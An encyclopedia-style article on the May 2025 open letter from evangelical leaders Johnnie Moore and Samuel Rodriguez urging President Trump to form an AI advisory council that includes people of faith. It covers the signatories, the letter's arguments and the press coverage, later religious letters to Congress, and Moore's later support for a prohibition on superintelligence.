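# The May 2025 evangelical leaders' letter to President Trump on artificial intelligence

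## Who sent the letter, and the policy debate it entered

"Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership" is an open letter of 21 May 2025 to President Donald Trump about artificial intelligence (AI) from the evangelical Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez and a group of fellow Christians. They asked him to set up an advisory council that included people of faith and ethicists.

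Evangelicals are Protestants who stress conversion, the authority of the Bible and spreading the faith. White evangelicals make up roughly a quarter of American voters, according to Chow's *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (2025), and they are a core part of Trump's electorate. Trump therefore had more political reason to pay attention to a letter from their pastors than to most appeals about AI.

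### American AI policy in May 2025

By the time Moore and Rodriguez wrote, the administration had already chosen to move quickly on AI. On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. The same officials had to review everything federal agencies had done under President Biden's October 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which Trump had revoked, and identify any actions that hindered the new policy so that agencies could suspend, revise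 or rescind them.

The order involves the budget office, the economic and domestic policy advisers, and any agency head the three officials consider relevant. It gives no role to anyone outside government, including clergy and ethicists. The plan was due within 180 days, by 22 July, about two months after the letter came out.

The administration described AI as a race for leadership in the technology, above all between the United States and China. *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Perrigo's article for TIME, reported that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a skilled person. David Sacks, Trump's "AI czar", had warned that regulation would endanger the American position in that race. Perrigo also reported that many of the White House's AI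 advisers dismissed the fear that a smarter-than-human system might turn hostile or escape control. Trump was promoting the everyday use of AI as well. In April he had signed an order on AI education and created a White House task force to help draft programmes for schools, as Parks (2025) noted in *Trump praised by faith leaders for AI leadership*.

Moore and Rodriguez's letter cited the name chosen by Pope Leo XIV, who was elected on 8 May. In his first formal speech to the College of Cardinals on 10 May, eleven days before the letter, he said he had taken the name in homage to Leo XIII, who was pope during the first industrial revolution. He spoke of a new industrial revolution and of developments in AI "that pose new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice and labor", as the US bishops' conference quoted him in USCCB's *Pope Leo* (2025).

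### Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez

Moore is a minister and public relations executive who signed the letter as president of the Congress of Christian Leaders. He founded the Kairos Company, a public relations firm, after some years running communications at Liberty University, the evangelical university in Virginia. His tie to Trump goes back to the first campaign, which named him to its Evangelical Executive Advisory Board on 21 June 2016 (Trump Campaign, 2016). Board members were to meet regularly and advise Trump on matters important to evangelicals, but they did not have to endorse him. The board had no standing in government. During Trump's first term, Moore belonged to a looser circle of evangelical advisers around the president. From 2018 to 2021 he also served on the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal advisory body that monitors religious persecution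 abroad. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Intent to Appoint Individuals* (2020) includes him in its list for the commission.

Rodriguez pastors a megachurch in Sacramento and leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference (NHCLC), a network of Hispanic evangelicals that he founded in 2000. He is ordained in the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination. He has advised presidents of both parties. He worked with George W. Bush's administration on immigration reform, and under Barack Obama he served on task forces on fatherhood and reducing abortion, as part of the White House's partnership programme with religious groups. Tony Suarez, then the NHCLC's executive vice president, was on Trump's 2016 board, but Rodriguez was not. In January 2017 Rodriguez read from the Sermon on the Mount at Trump's first inauguration.

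There is no sign that Moore held an advisory post when the letter came out. His commission term had ended four years earlier, and the coverage of the letter mentions no current government title for him. Rodriguez's status is less clear. Some biographical accounts describe him as a member of the White House Faith Office, the president's office for relations with religious groups, during the second term, and he was one of the pastors who prayed over Trump in the Oval Office on 19 March 2025. But "member" may mean only that he had regular access. The NHCLC has publicised the Faith Office's decision to feature its work, which is evidence of good relations but not of an appointment, and Rodriguez gave only his NHCLC affiliation on the letter. NewsBusters' *‘Divine Providence’ Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say* (2025) credits both men with White House advisory roles under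 Republican and Democratic administrations. This is true of Rodriguez, but Moore's known White House ties are to Trump, and his one federal post was on a commission outside the White House.

The two affiliations at the top of the letter overlap. Moore and Rodriguez founded the Congress of Christian Leaders together, The Christian Post reported in *Sam Rodriguez, Johnnie Moore Launch New 'Congress of Christian Leaders'*. The May 2018 announcement, on The Kairos Company's *Johnnie Moore* page, lists Rodriguez as chairman and Moore as president. The Kairos Company also published a statement that Rodriguez issued in June 2020, which Moore and other leaders joined. The two men had also lobbied together. Accounts of Trump's prison reform trace it to a 2017 White House dinner where both talked with Jared Kushner and Ivanka Trump. The letter therefore came from partners with some experience of this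 president, and their lead signatures carry less weight than those of two independent organisations that had reached the same view.

Johnnie Moore is easy to confuse with Russell Moore, another evangelical who has spoken publicly about AI but whose name is not on the 2025 letter. Russell Moore is a theologian who led the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the Southern Baptist Convention's public-policy arm, from 2013 to 2021 and then edited the magazine Christianity Today.

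Russell Moore's commission released the main evangelical precedent, a statement of principles on AI, on 11 April 2019. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, including J. D. Greear, then the Southern Baptists' president, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). Its twelve articles of affirmations and denials covered subjects from medicine to war. The signatories held that people can never hand their moral responsibility to a machine. They closed by declaring that they did not fear the future, since nothing humans create could replace humans as bearers of God's image. David Brenner of the group AI and Faith found the statement strong on theology and weaker on practical issues. The 2025 signatories instead wrote to a president and treated machines beyond human control as a practical danger.

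### The part of the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a secular nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns against extreme risks from advanced AI, hosts the letter's text and signatures on its page *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Perrigo reported that FLI representatives also shared the letter with journalists. According to FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the launch took place on 21 May at a conference on religious freedom at the Catholic University of America in Washington. Moore sat on a panel there with FLI's president, Max Tegmark, and Suhail Khan, a Microsoft adviser on religious freedom. Will Jones, who runs FLI's work with religions, moderated.

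The letter was a public campaign from its first day, and reporters may have had the text before the White House did. Moore gave The Christian Post an interview the day before the release, and its article *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* reported that the letter would be delivered to the White House in the coming days. Perrigo, however, reports that the two ministers sent it on the Wednesday itself.

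Who drafted the letter is unknown. Parks wrote that Moore and Rodriguez "spearheaded" it, which could mean writing it, recruiting signatories or both, and FLI refers to it as Moore's. The letter's central position is to favour useful AI tools and oppose smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. According to FLI, Tegmark drew a very similar distinction at a Vatican event in October 2024, between tools that help humanity and an AGI over which people could lose control. But the signatories also insist that America must win the AI race, while FLI describes the race to AGI as the source of the danger. An FLI employee working alone is therefore unlikely to have written that passage, whereas a minister who had read FLI's material or talked with Tegmark could have written the whole letter.

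There is no public evidence that money changed hands over the letter either, though FLI does fund religious work on AI. Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which closed in February 2026, offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to $1.5 million in all, and quoted the evangelical letter as an example of the moral "red lines" FLI wanted applicants to draw. FLI had already supported other religious projects through grants and contracts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced one that prepares teaching materials for evangelical churches in southern California and for mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $174,000 for another, a Latter-day Saint project. Both announcements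 came after the letter, and neither project has any stated connection with it. Because FLI uses contracts as well as grants, the lack of a grant entry for Moore or Rodriguez would not rule out payment.

### The signatures

Press accounts differ on how many people signed the letter. Perrigo mentioned two, Moore and Rodriguez. On the day of release, NewsBusters counted a dozen and The Christian Post reported "about a dozen". Parks counted 18 on 1 June. A January 2026 copy of FLI's page lists 32 signatories.

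Reported counts of signatories differ mostly because the list stayed open. Moore and Rodriguez invited others to join them, and the page has a form for Christian leaders and for leaders of other faiths who agree "in solidarity". The list grew from a dozen names to 18 in eleven days and to 32 over the following months. Later signatures don't explain Perrigo's figure of two, since other outlets reported a dozen on the same day. Perrigo probably named the organisers and left out the rest.

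The page lists the 32 names without dates. Moore, Rodriguez, Doug Clay and Tim Clinton come first, and The Christian Post named all four at the launch. The other 28 appear alphabetically, by first name or title, so readers cannot tell from the list which of them were among the original dozen and which filled in the form months later.

Nine of the 32 signatories state a role in the NHCLC or the Assemblies of God. Five, including Rodriguez, hold NHCLC positions, and five have Assemblies of God posts or credentials; Gilberto Velez, the NHCLC's board chairman, is in both groups. The most prominent signatory from the denomination is Clay, its general superintendent. Others have ties to Moore. Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors, served with him on Trump's 2016 board, as did the lawyer Sealy Yates. The letter lists Yates as the founder of My Faith Votes, and Moore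 was that group's national spokesperson in 2016, according to Religion News Service (2016). Including Moore, at least twelve signatories come from the organisers' own churches, boards and earlier ventures.

The other signatories are a varied group. The page's heading refers to "Christian leaders of the USA", yet the names include a retired Church of England vicar and the founder of a French website on digital ethics. Ben Christensen is a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and Ted Peters is an emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union in California. Scott Cleland worked on communications policy in the administration of the first President Bush. Several others are private individuals. One signs as "Christian and father", another as a husband, grandfather and businessman, and Joanna Nicholas gives no role. The signatories appear to have written these descriptions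 themselves. Because the list includes private individuals, the total of 32 is a poor measure of institutional support. Even Clay's signature is that of an individual with a title, and nothing on the page indicates that the Assemblies of God or any other church body voted to endorse the letter.

Moore, Clinton and Yates were the only three of the 26 members of Trump's 2016 board who signed the letter. Those who did not sign include Paula White, Robert Jeffress, Jack Graham, Jentezen Franklin and Ralph Reed, the founder of the Faith and Freedom Coalition. Nobody has published their reasons, and there is no record of whether Moore or Rodriguez asked them to sign. The board was nine years old by then, so it is only a rough measure of the letter's reach among Trump's religious allies.

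The large evangelical institutions are also missing from the signatures. No signatory claims a role in the Southern Baptist Convention or its policy commission, which had led evangelical work on AI in 2019. No one signed on behalf of the National Association of Evangelicals either, although Rodriguez joined its board in 2006 and Moore's firm listed him as a trustee in 2018. Chow reported that later in 2025 the association joined a separate coalition that urged the House of Representatives to rein in chatbots.

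## What the letter says and asks for

The letter is a little over 600 words. It begins and ends with praise for Trump. In between, Moore, Rodriguez and the other signatories warn about AI, say they support science and economic growth, make one concrete request and explain how they think America should win the AI race.

### The praise, the warnings and the appeal to science

The signatories call Trump "the AI President" because he returned to office just as the technology took off, and they believe he leads the world "by Divine Providence to also guide AI". Near the end they add that God has positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther. In that story, a Persian official has obtained a decree to kill the empire's Jews, and Mordecai urges his cousin Esther, the Jewish queen, to risk her life by pleading with the king. He tells her she may have gained her throne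 for just such a moment, but he only asks "who knows?", while the signatories are surer about Trump. Evangelical readers know the story, in which high office brings a duty. If God gave Trump power just as AI arrived, then Trump has to answer for what happens with it.

The letter's only clear biblical quotation is from Esther. The letter doesn't mention sin or the belief that God made people in his image, which was central to the 2019 evangelical statement. The signatories rely mostly on secular authorities for their account of AI's dangers. They cite "bold statements" by hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, then Elon Musk ("our friend"), Bill Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI and, last, Pope Leo XIV. They don't identify the statements, but say they warn of "massive human suffering". The best-known statement they might mean, FLI's open letter of March 2023, went further. *'Doomsday Clock'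 Ticks* (Hallowell, 2023) quoted its question about whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

The signatories misquoted Altman. In their version, he said AI could plausibly destroy the world, with "lots of great companies" appearing along the way. Altman made the remark at an Airbnb conference in 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* quotes him as predicting that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies "in the meantime". Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* gives a more hesitant wording ("probably, most likely, sort of") and treats the remark as an informal comment, not a forecast. The signatories put quotation marks around a paraphrase, left out that the remark was ten years old, and weakened "most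 likely" to "plausible". That last change hurts their own case, so they were probably careless rather than trying to exaggerate.

The published wording was available on their host's website, in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). The article also includes a comment from the same event that would have suited a letter to a president better. Altman said that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research and development.

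The signatories write that Gates "recently predicted that AI will cause mass unemployment". He had said something close to that. When Jimmy Fallon asked him on The Tonight Show in February 2025 whether we would still need humans, he answered "Not for most things" (TheWrap, *Bill Gates Predicts We Won't Need Humans 'For Most Things'*). But he was talking about free medical advice and tutoring in a world short of doctors and teachers, and he wondered whether people should work two or three days a week. Fore (2025), in *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming*, notes that Gates made a similar prediction in 2023 and said that the purpose of life is not just to do jobs.

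Mass unemployment is a fair inference from all this, but Gates presented the change largely as a gain. He did call its speed "a little bit scary" in another interview, described in NBC DFW's *Bill Gates*. The same article quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who would have been a better source to cite for mass unemployment. He had written that AI tools are "fundamentally labor replacing" and expected them to destabilise the workforce.

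After the warnings, the signatories say they are "pro-science". They visit hospitals and universities that Christian scientists and teachers founded, and they use the latest technology to reach millions of people online. They also favour prosperity and American economic leadership. They do not want the AI revolution to slow down and would like to see it "accelerating responsibly", though they never explain what would make acceleration irresponsible.

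### One request and two hopes

The signatories then "suggest" that Trump convene an advisory council, or delegate authority to an existing agency or council. It would bring together leaders who ask what AI should do as well as what it can do. They ask him to set up nothing else, and they propose no size, deadline, budget or reporting line. The only authority they describe is the authority to convene people, so a council could meet the request in full without ever examining an unreleased AI model.

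The signatories attach two hopes to the request. One is that the United States is "doing everything necessary" to stop "nefarious actors" from using AI against the American way of life, though they propose no measures for doing so. The other is that "all of these efforts" will involve people of faith, ethicists and others whose main concern is not commercial. They probably wanted a voice in AI policy generally and worded this second hope loosely, since read literally it would bring clergy into the security work against hostile users as well as onto the council.

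Some press accounts made the request sound larger than it was. NewsBusters listed four recommendations by counting the council, its guiding question and the two hopes separately. It also said the council would monitor and evaluate AI development, a task that is not in the letter, and its headline described Trump as ordained to "constrain" AI. Fox News reported that the signatories cited Musk, Gates and Altman as warning that AI would take jobs in most industries, but the letter links only Gates to unemployment and makes no claim about most industries.

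Chow includes the letter in an account of religious leaders who want politicians to enact AI "guardrails". The letter uses the word once, about human beings who live "without any guardrails", so it refers to limits on how people live, not rules for AI companies. The words "regulation", "China" and "dignity" do not appear in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. The Christian Post wrote that the letter mentions Pope Leo's comments and then quoted his words on human dignity, but the letter refers only to his choice of name. Someone who knew the letter only from these articles could easily expect it to call for regulation.

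### The argument about the AI race

The signatories do not set out their reasoning in order, but the text supports this reconstruction:

1. America must win the AI race.
2. It must not win at any cost.
3. It should therefore build useful tools quickly, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".
4. People with commercial motives will not give this limit enough weight by themselves.
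5. The president should therefore also take advice from people with other motives, including people of faith and ethicists.

The letter only implies the claim about commercial motives, and its signatories accuse no company of wrongdoing. Moore made the claim openly in his interview with The Christian Post, saying that self-interest, profit or security could not be the only concern of the people making decisions about AI. By including security, he extended the point from companies to governments.

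The signatories' demand to win is hard to reconcile with the limit they set on what may be done to win. They write "There is no alternative. We must win," which allows no exceptions, and then make one. The best way to reconcile the two is to say that a country has not won if it builds a machine nobody can control. Whether this works depends on what winning means, and the signatories neither define it nor name a rival. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, did both in a speech in Washington three weeks later. According to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race*, he called China the main competitor and said it would be a win if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global computing power in five years. A country could in principle reach that share with medical tools and office software. But in the race to AGI that Perrigo described, winning may require building something close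 to the machines the signatories fear.

The leaders oppose machines "that nobody knows how to control", so a company that could control a smarter-than-human machine might be free to build one. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence went further by calling for a prohibition.

Suppose an American lab tells the White House that its next model will be harder to control than its last, but that without it a Chinese rival will take the lead. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described chief executives making a similar argument, that they could not slow down for fear that China would catch up.

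If Trump consulted the letter, he could cite "we must win" to justify building the model or "not at any cost" to justify holding it back. The signatories don't say how much loss of control is too much, how to test for control, or who should judge. The lab could reply that it knows how to control the model well enough. Even if the whole council disagreed, it could only tell the president so. The lab would not have to wait for the council's advice or show it the model.

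### David Sacks's objection

In his June 2025 speech, Sacks again warned against regulation. He said you could not "regulate your way through the AI race" and that the country had to let private companies innovate. Losing, he said, would hurt the economy and the military and shift the balance of power. That December, he told the radio host Hugh Hewitt how regulation might make America lose the race. If all 50 states demand reports with their own definitions and deadlines, he argued, the big companies will manage but start-ups will struggle to comply (Hewitt 2025, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*).

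Sacks left the AI post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported, but he kept making the argument. In June he put the American lead over China at six to nine months. He said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that an "FDA for AI", by which he meant an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, could make the US lose that lead.

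The signatories can reply that they asked for advice, not regulation. An advisory council does not issue licences or collect compliance reports, and meetings of ministers and ethicists in Washington would not make start-ups fall behind. They also agree with Sacks that America has to win.

This reply works best if the council changes very little. But a council whose advice never delays a model offers weak protection against machines that nobody can control. Whenever Trump follows the advice and holds a model back, the country loses time, and Sacks has said that with such a short lead "every month counts". The council could avoid this problem by recommending, for example, more money for research on controlling AI, much as Altman proposed in 2015. The signatories do not mention this option.

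They also disagree with Sacks about the facts. He told Hewitt that fears of machines turning on people were "pretty much in the realm of science fiction", since chatbots resemble a better web search and cannot set their own objectives. But the signatories are worried about autonomous machines that surpass people, and a chatbot's obedience is weak evidence of how those would behave. The signatories, however, offer no technical evidence, only the opinions of well-known people. Sacks is closer to them on the danger from hostile users. In the June 2026 interview he said some advanced models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, and he compared Anthropic's Mythos to a cyber weapon.

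### Do religions warn against a world without work?

In the theological passage, the signatories write that creating an intelligence greater than our own raises "profound theological and ethical questions", but they don't say what the questions are. They then describe religion as wisdom that compounds over the centuries and claim, without citing any text or tradition, that "virtually all religious traditions" warn against a world where work is no longer necessary.

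ILO's *Convergences* (2012), a handbook from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour, is a useful check because it compares five traditions. Partners that included the World Council of Churches, a Vatican council and an Islamic educational organisation verified the sections on their own faiths. All five traditions value work:

- Protestants regard it as a calling from God and a duty.
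- Catholics believe that people share in the Creator's activity through their work.
- Islam treats lawful work as a form of worship, and does not encourage Muslims to give up earning a living even to worship God.
- Judaism considers work a privilege and an obligation.
- Many Buddhists see it as a source of independence and personal growth.

However, valuing work is different from warning against a world that no longer needs it. The handbook is mainly concerned with poor wages, forced labour, unemployment and other harms to people who need a job to live. Its section on Judaism also cautions that people can become imprisoned by labour, and the Hebrew word *avodah* can mean service in the Temple or the work of slaves. *The Corporeal, the Physical, and Work in Maimonides' Teachings* (2024) reports that some rabbis saw work as a religious value and others saw it as merely a necessity of life.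 The second group would have had less reason to fear its disappearance.

Christians also disagree. The business professor Larry Locke comes close to the letter's view in Christian Scholar's Review's *The Curse That Sanctifies Us All*. He argues that Genesis gives humans work before the Fall and that hard work since then has taught people patience and sacrifice, so a world without it would lose the conditions in which people learn to love. *A World Without Work?*, by Brown, Manjikian and colleagues, likewise treats work as fundamental to human life because Adam worked in Eden. But Locke also insists that human worth does not depend on productivity. Catholic Stand's *Work Is Not Our Purpose* uses the same belief to suggest that the end of forced work may not threaten human dignity.

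"Virtually all" is too strong for the signatories' claim about religion and the loss of work. They could have defended a smaller claim, that many religions honour work and some of their thinkers fear losing it. The other half of their sentence, about people living without guardrails, is easier to defend because the major religions all have rules of conduct. The case for a council doesn't depend on either claim, but these are the only examples the signatories give of what religious wisdom could contribute to one.

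### What Moore said in 2023 and 2025

Moore's interviews show what one of the organisers thought, but the other signatories endorsed only the text of the letter.

In March 2023 Moore supported FLI's call for a six-month pause on large AI experiments, which Musk and scientists had signed. "I think we ought to pause", he told Hallowell. He feared an arms race in autonomous weapons, North Korea having AI, and machines that "make the decisions for themselves". He wanted an immediate summit in the United States to "set parameters" for the technology, with religious leaders, ethicists and people "from between the coasts". He was also worried about sounding hostile to science, and wrote that he was not a flat-earth type of religious person.

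By May 2025 he no longer spoke of a pause. He told The Christian Post he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He said America had to move "faster than any country in the world", but he still listed weaponised AI, "uncontrollable machines" and disruption to knowledge work among the risks.

Moore now worried about overreaction too. He said that "bad, paranoid policy" had basically stopped nuclear power in the United States for 30 years, and he did not want the same to happen to AI. The comparison is only partly accurate, because new reactor orders nearly stopped after the 1970s but existing plants kept supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity. It also fits the useful tools in the letter better than the smarter-than-human machines the letter opposes, since engineers knew how to run a reactor and the signatories object that nobody knows how to control such machines.

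In an interview, he was more specific about the council than the letter is. He said it should be "non-partisan and merit-based", independent of lobbyists, and similar to other presidential advisory boards. Its main goal should be to consider social and ethical questions, not economic or security dominance. These conditions would have given the White House criteria for judging a council, but the letter to Trump does not include them.

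Moore sounded more alarmed when he told the news agency AFP that "the current risk equation is just way too high to be tolerable" (*Pope's call to tame AI sets tone for Christian leaders*, 2025). If the risk is already intolerable, it is hard to see why AI should not slow down at all until the risk is reduced. Moore called for reducing the risk but did not say how to do that while moving faster than every other country.

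In both 2023 and 2025, he welcomed innovation, feared machines beyond human control, distrusted purely commercial motives, and wanted believers and ethicists involved. But his requests were weaker in 2025. He no longer called for a pause, and he asked for an advisory council instead of a summit to set parameters. His 2023 reasoning may explain part of the change. He had told Hallowell that America could safely pause because it was, in Hallowell's paraphrase, "leaps and bounds ahead", and that argument is no longer persuasive once the lead looks small.

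## How the press and other religious leaders responded

At least five outlets reported on the letter between 21 May and 1 June 2025. All quoted it mostly accurately, but they led with very different parts of it.

### Warning or praise

Perrigo's article in TIME, published the day the letter was released, opened with the dangers of out-of-control AI and of automating human labour. He described the letter as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups. He also discussed it alongside Catholic teaching, including a January 2025 Vatican document that called it idolatry to put something made by humans in God's place. He gave more weight to the letter's disagreement with Trump than to its praise of him, writing that it was "couched in adulatory language" but differed from the president's approach to governing AI.

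The same afternoon, NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the news media, led with "Divine Providence". In its account, God had picked Trump to protect people from the misuse of AI, combining the praise and the warning in a single claim. It also found it ironic that the signatories cited their friend Musk, who was promoting Tesla's AI-driven humanoid robot at the time.

The Christian Post put the advisory council in its headline and drew heavily on its interview with Moore. A day later the Christian website Crosswalk ran a shorter article that relied on The Christian Post's. *Evangelical Leaders Call on Trump to Lead with Godly Wisdom* (Quintanilla, 2025) quoted the request for a council correctly, but the summary above the article described a council that would ensure AI developed with "biblical wisdom". The letter contains neither "godly" nor "biblical", and the council it proposes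 could include a secular ethicist.

Fox News was the last to cover the letter, on 1 June. Its headline put the faith leaders' praise for Trump's leadership on AI before their warning of "potential peril". Parks wrote that they had warned about technology advancing at an out-of-control pace. The signatories do mention the pace of development, but they fear losing control of the machines themselves.

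The letter contains both praise and warnings, so TIME and Fox News could each find support for their angle. Even "Divine Providence" can be read as flattery or as a reminder of duty. A TIME reader would probably have concluded that evangelical leaders were challenging the president, and a Fox News reader that they were backing him with some reservations. The Fox News version is closer to the letter's tone, though TIME's is closer to what would have been new to the White House, which already wanted to win the AI race.

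In December 2025, Chow summarised the letter in TIME in almost the same words as Perrigo's opening sentence, as a warning about out-of-control AI and automation. He went further by listing it among efforts that put Christian leaders "in opposition to Donald Trump and his tech allies", and he left out the praise, the council and the insistence on winning. By then other Christian leaders were fighting the administration over state AI laws, which made it easy to read the May letter as the start of that fight.

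None of the five news articles quotes anyone who disagreed with the letter. In a friendly opinion piece in RealClearReligion on 3 June, Brendan Steinhauser and Luka Ladan wrote that the evangelicals had echoed Pope Leo's sentiments. Both are Catholics who work with the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group that Steinhauser runs, so they were not neutral. No criticism from theologians, secular commentators or AI accelerationists has surfaced, though some may exist in sermons, podcasts or social media posts.

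It is more likely that few people outside the religious and AI safety press noticed a short letter with a modest request than that the silence meant agreement. The claim that God had positioned Trump to guide AI was an obvious one for theologians to dispute, and accelerationists in the administration did attack the fears behind the letter. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported in October that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had dismissed existential risk from AI, and that Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering".

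### Other religious leaders write to Congress

Other religious leaders soon wrote to Congress. The US Catholic bishops sent policy recommendations on AI in a letter that their conference, the USCCB, dates to 9 June 2025. They wanted human dignity to be at the centre of technological development.

Two weeks later, on 23 June, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders on technology policy, made a much more specific demand. Congress was considering a large budget bill that included a moratorium on state regulation of AI. The coalition wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers, asking them to remove the moratorium. It also asked them to reject a plan to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept regulating AI, which it called "coercion."

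The coalition's argument was mainly about who should govern AI. It said that states are closer to the people AI affects and have often tried out protections that the country later adopted. It also argued that if Congress stopped the states from acting, large technology companies would largely decide the rules. The coalition supported a strong federal framework as long as it did not displace state law. The harms it listed were predatory online environments for children, AI-made pornographic images of people who had not consented, and opaque algorithms that make decisions about workers. It did not mention smarter-than-human machines or the race with China.

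Fourteen people signed the June letter by name, including an imam at Duke University, the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. None of them had signed the May letter. Different organisations represented Hispanic evangelicals in the two efforts. Rodriguez's NHCLC did so in May, and Gabriel and Jeanette Salguero signed the June letter for the National Latino Evangelical Coalition.

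After the Senate voted down the moratorium, its supporters tried in November to pass it through the annual defence bill. On 24 November the same coalition, now using the English name Word & Wisdom, sent congressional leaders a revised version of its June letter. The coalition kept most of the text and asked the leaders to oppose any preemption of state AI laws, in the defence bill or elsewhere. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the revised letter.

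Thirteen of the 14 people who signed in June signed again, and the list grew to 46 names, including 19 rabbis. (Chow's figure of 43 faith leaders appears to count three pairs of co-signers as one each.) Mat Staver, founder of the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel, also signed, which gave the coalition more reach on the right than it had in June. As in June, no one who signed the May letter signed this one.

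The shift from advising the president to pressing Congress came mostly from a different group of people, not from a change of approach by Moore and Rodriguez's group. The second group had different worries and was reacting to a particular bill. Neither of its letters mentions the May letter, and Chow's reporting suggests another origin, the Faith Family Technology Network, a weekly meeting of religious leaders, academics and policy writers run by Michael Toscano and Brad Littlejohn. Its members wrote and circulated faith leaders' letters against preemption, talked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, and helped shape Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. The May letter may have encouraged some of them, but they had their own reasons and organisation.

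Secular AI groups hosted both the May and November letters. Chris MacKenzie, vice president of communications at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Chow that faith leaders have a real impact on members of Congress who are guided by their faith, especially on the right. This is a plausible reason for AI groups to seek religious allies, though MacKenzie has an interest in saying the alliance works.

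In April 2026, twenty religious leaders wrote to the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees about the military use of AI, Axios reported. They said that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine". Defence Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but the leaders objected that this phrase is poorly defined and that the defence secretary can change the policy without asking Congress. The obvious remedy is to write the limit into law, and Congress was about to debate the next defence bill. Moore had worried about autonomous weapons in 2023, but it is unclear whether he or anyone else who signed the May letter signed this one.

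### Moore's turn to prohibition

Moore's position had changed more than a reader of the May letter would expect. On 22 October 2025, FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories. Moore and Kim were among them, according to FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which is now dated March 2026.

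In his comment for the announcement, Moore reused the May letter's sentence on useful tools and uncontrollable machines, and added that creating superintelligent machines is "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". He now objected to superintelligence itself, not only to machines beyond control. His position was also stricter than the statement he was signing, which would allow development once its two conditions were met. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist, described the statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a ban "in the usual sense". Kim's comment was milder than Moore's, warning against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters".

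The October statement would require both scientists and the public to be convinced that a machine was controllable, whereas the May letter did not specify who should judge this. Neither document settles what America should do if a rival keeps building, nor does Moore's comment.

A day later, on 23 October, Moore, Kim and Gabriel Salguero signed a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders at a summit in Rome, hosted by the American Security Foundation. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes its "moral red line", which rules out superintelligence "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". The statement's conditions and definition of superintelligence are nearly the same as FLI's, so whoever drafted it had probably seen FLI's wording or worked with someone who had. The rest is more openly religious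 than the May letter, basing human dignity on creation in God's image and warning against worshipping AI.

The Rome gathering also brought Moore together with two leaders of the campaign in Congress. Nine months later, Kim cited the Rome statement in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article. He argued that a "pro-human worldview" would not emerge by itself and that "we must shape AI before it shapes us."

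By then both men had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it as an organisation as well. A coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, which FLI published on 4 March. The coalition repeated the call to prohibit superintelligence and went on to demand:

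- an off-switch for powerful AI systems;
- independent overseers with authority to prohibit highly autonomous systems whose controllability is in doubt;
- safety testing of chatbots before release, "like drugs";
- criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

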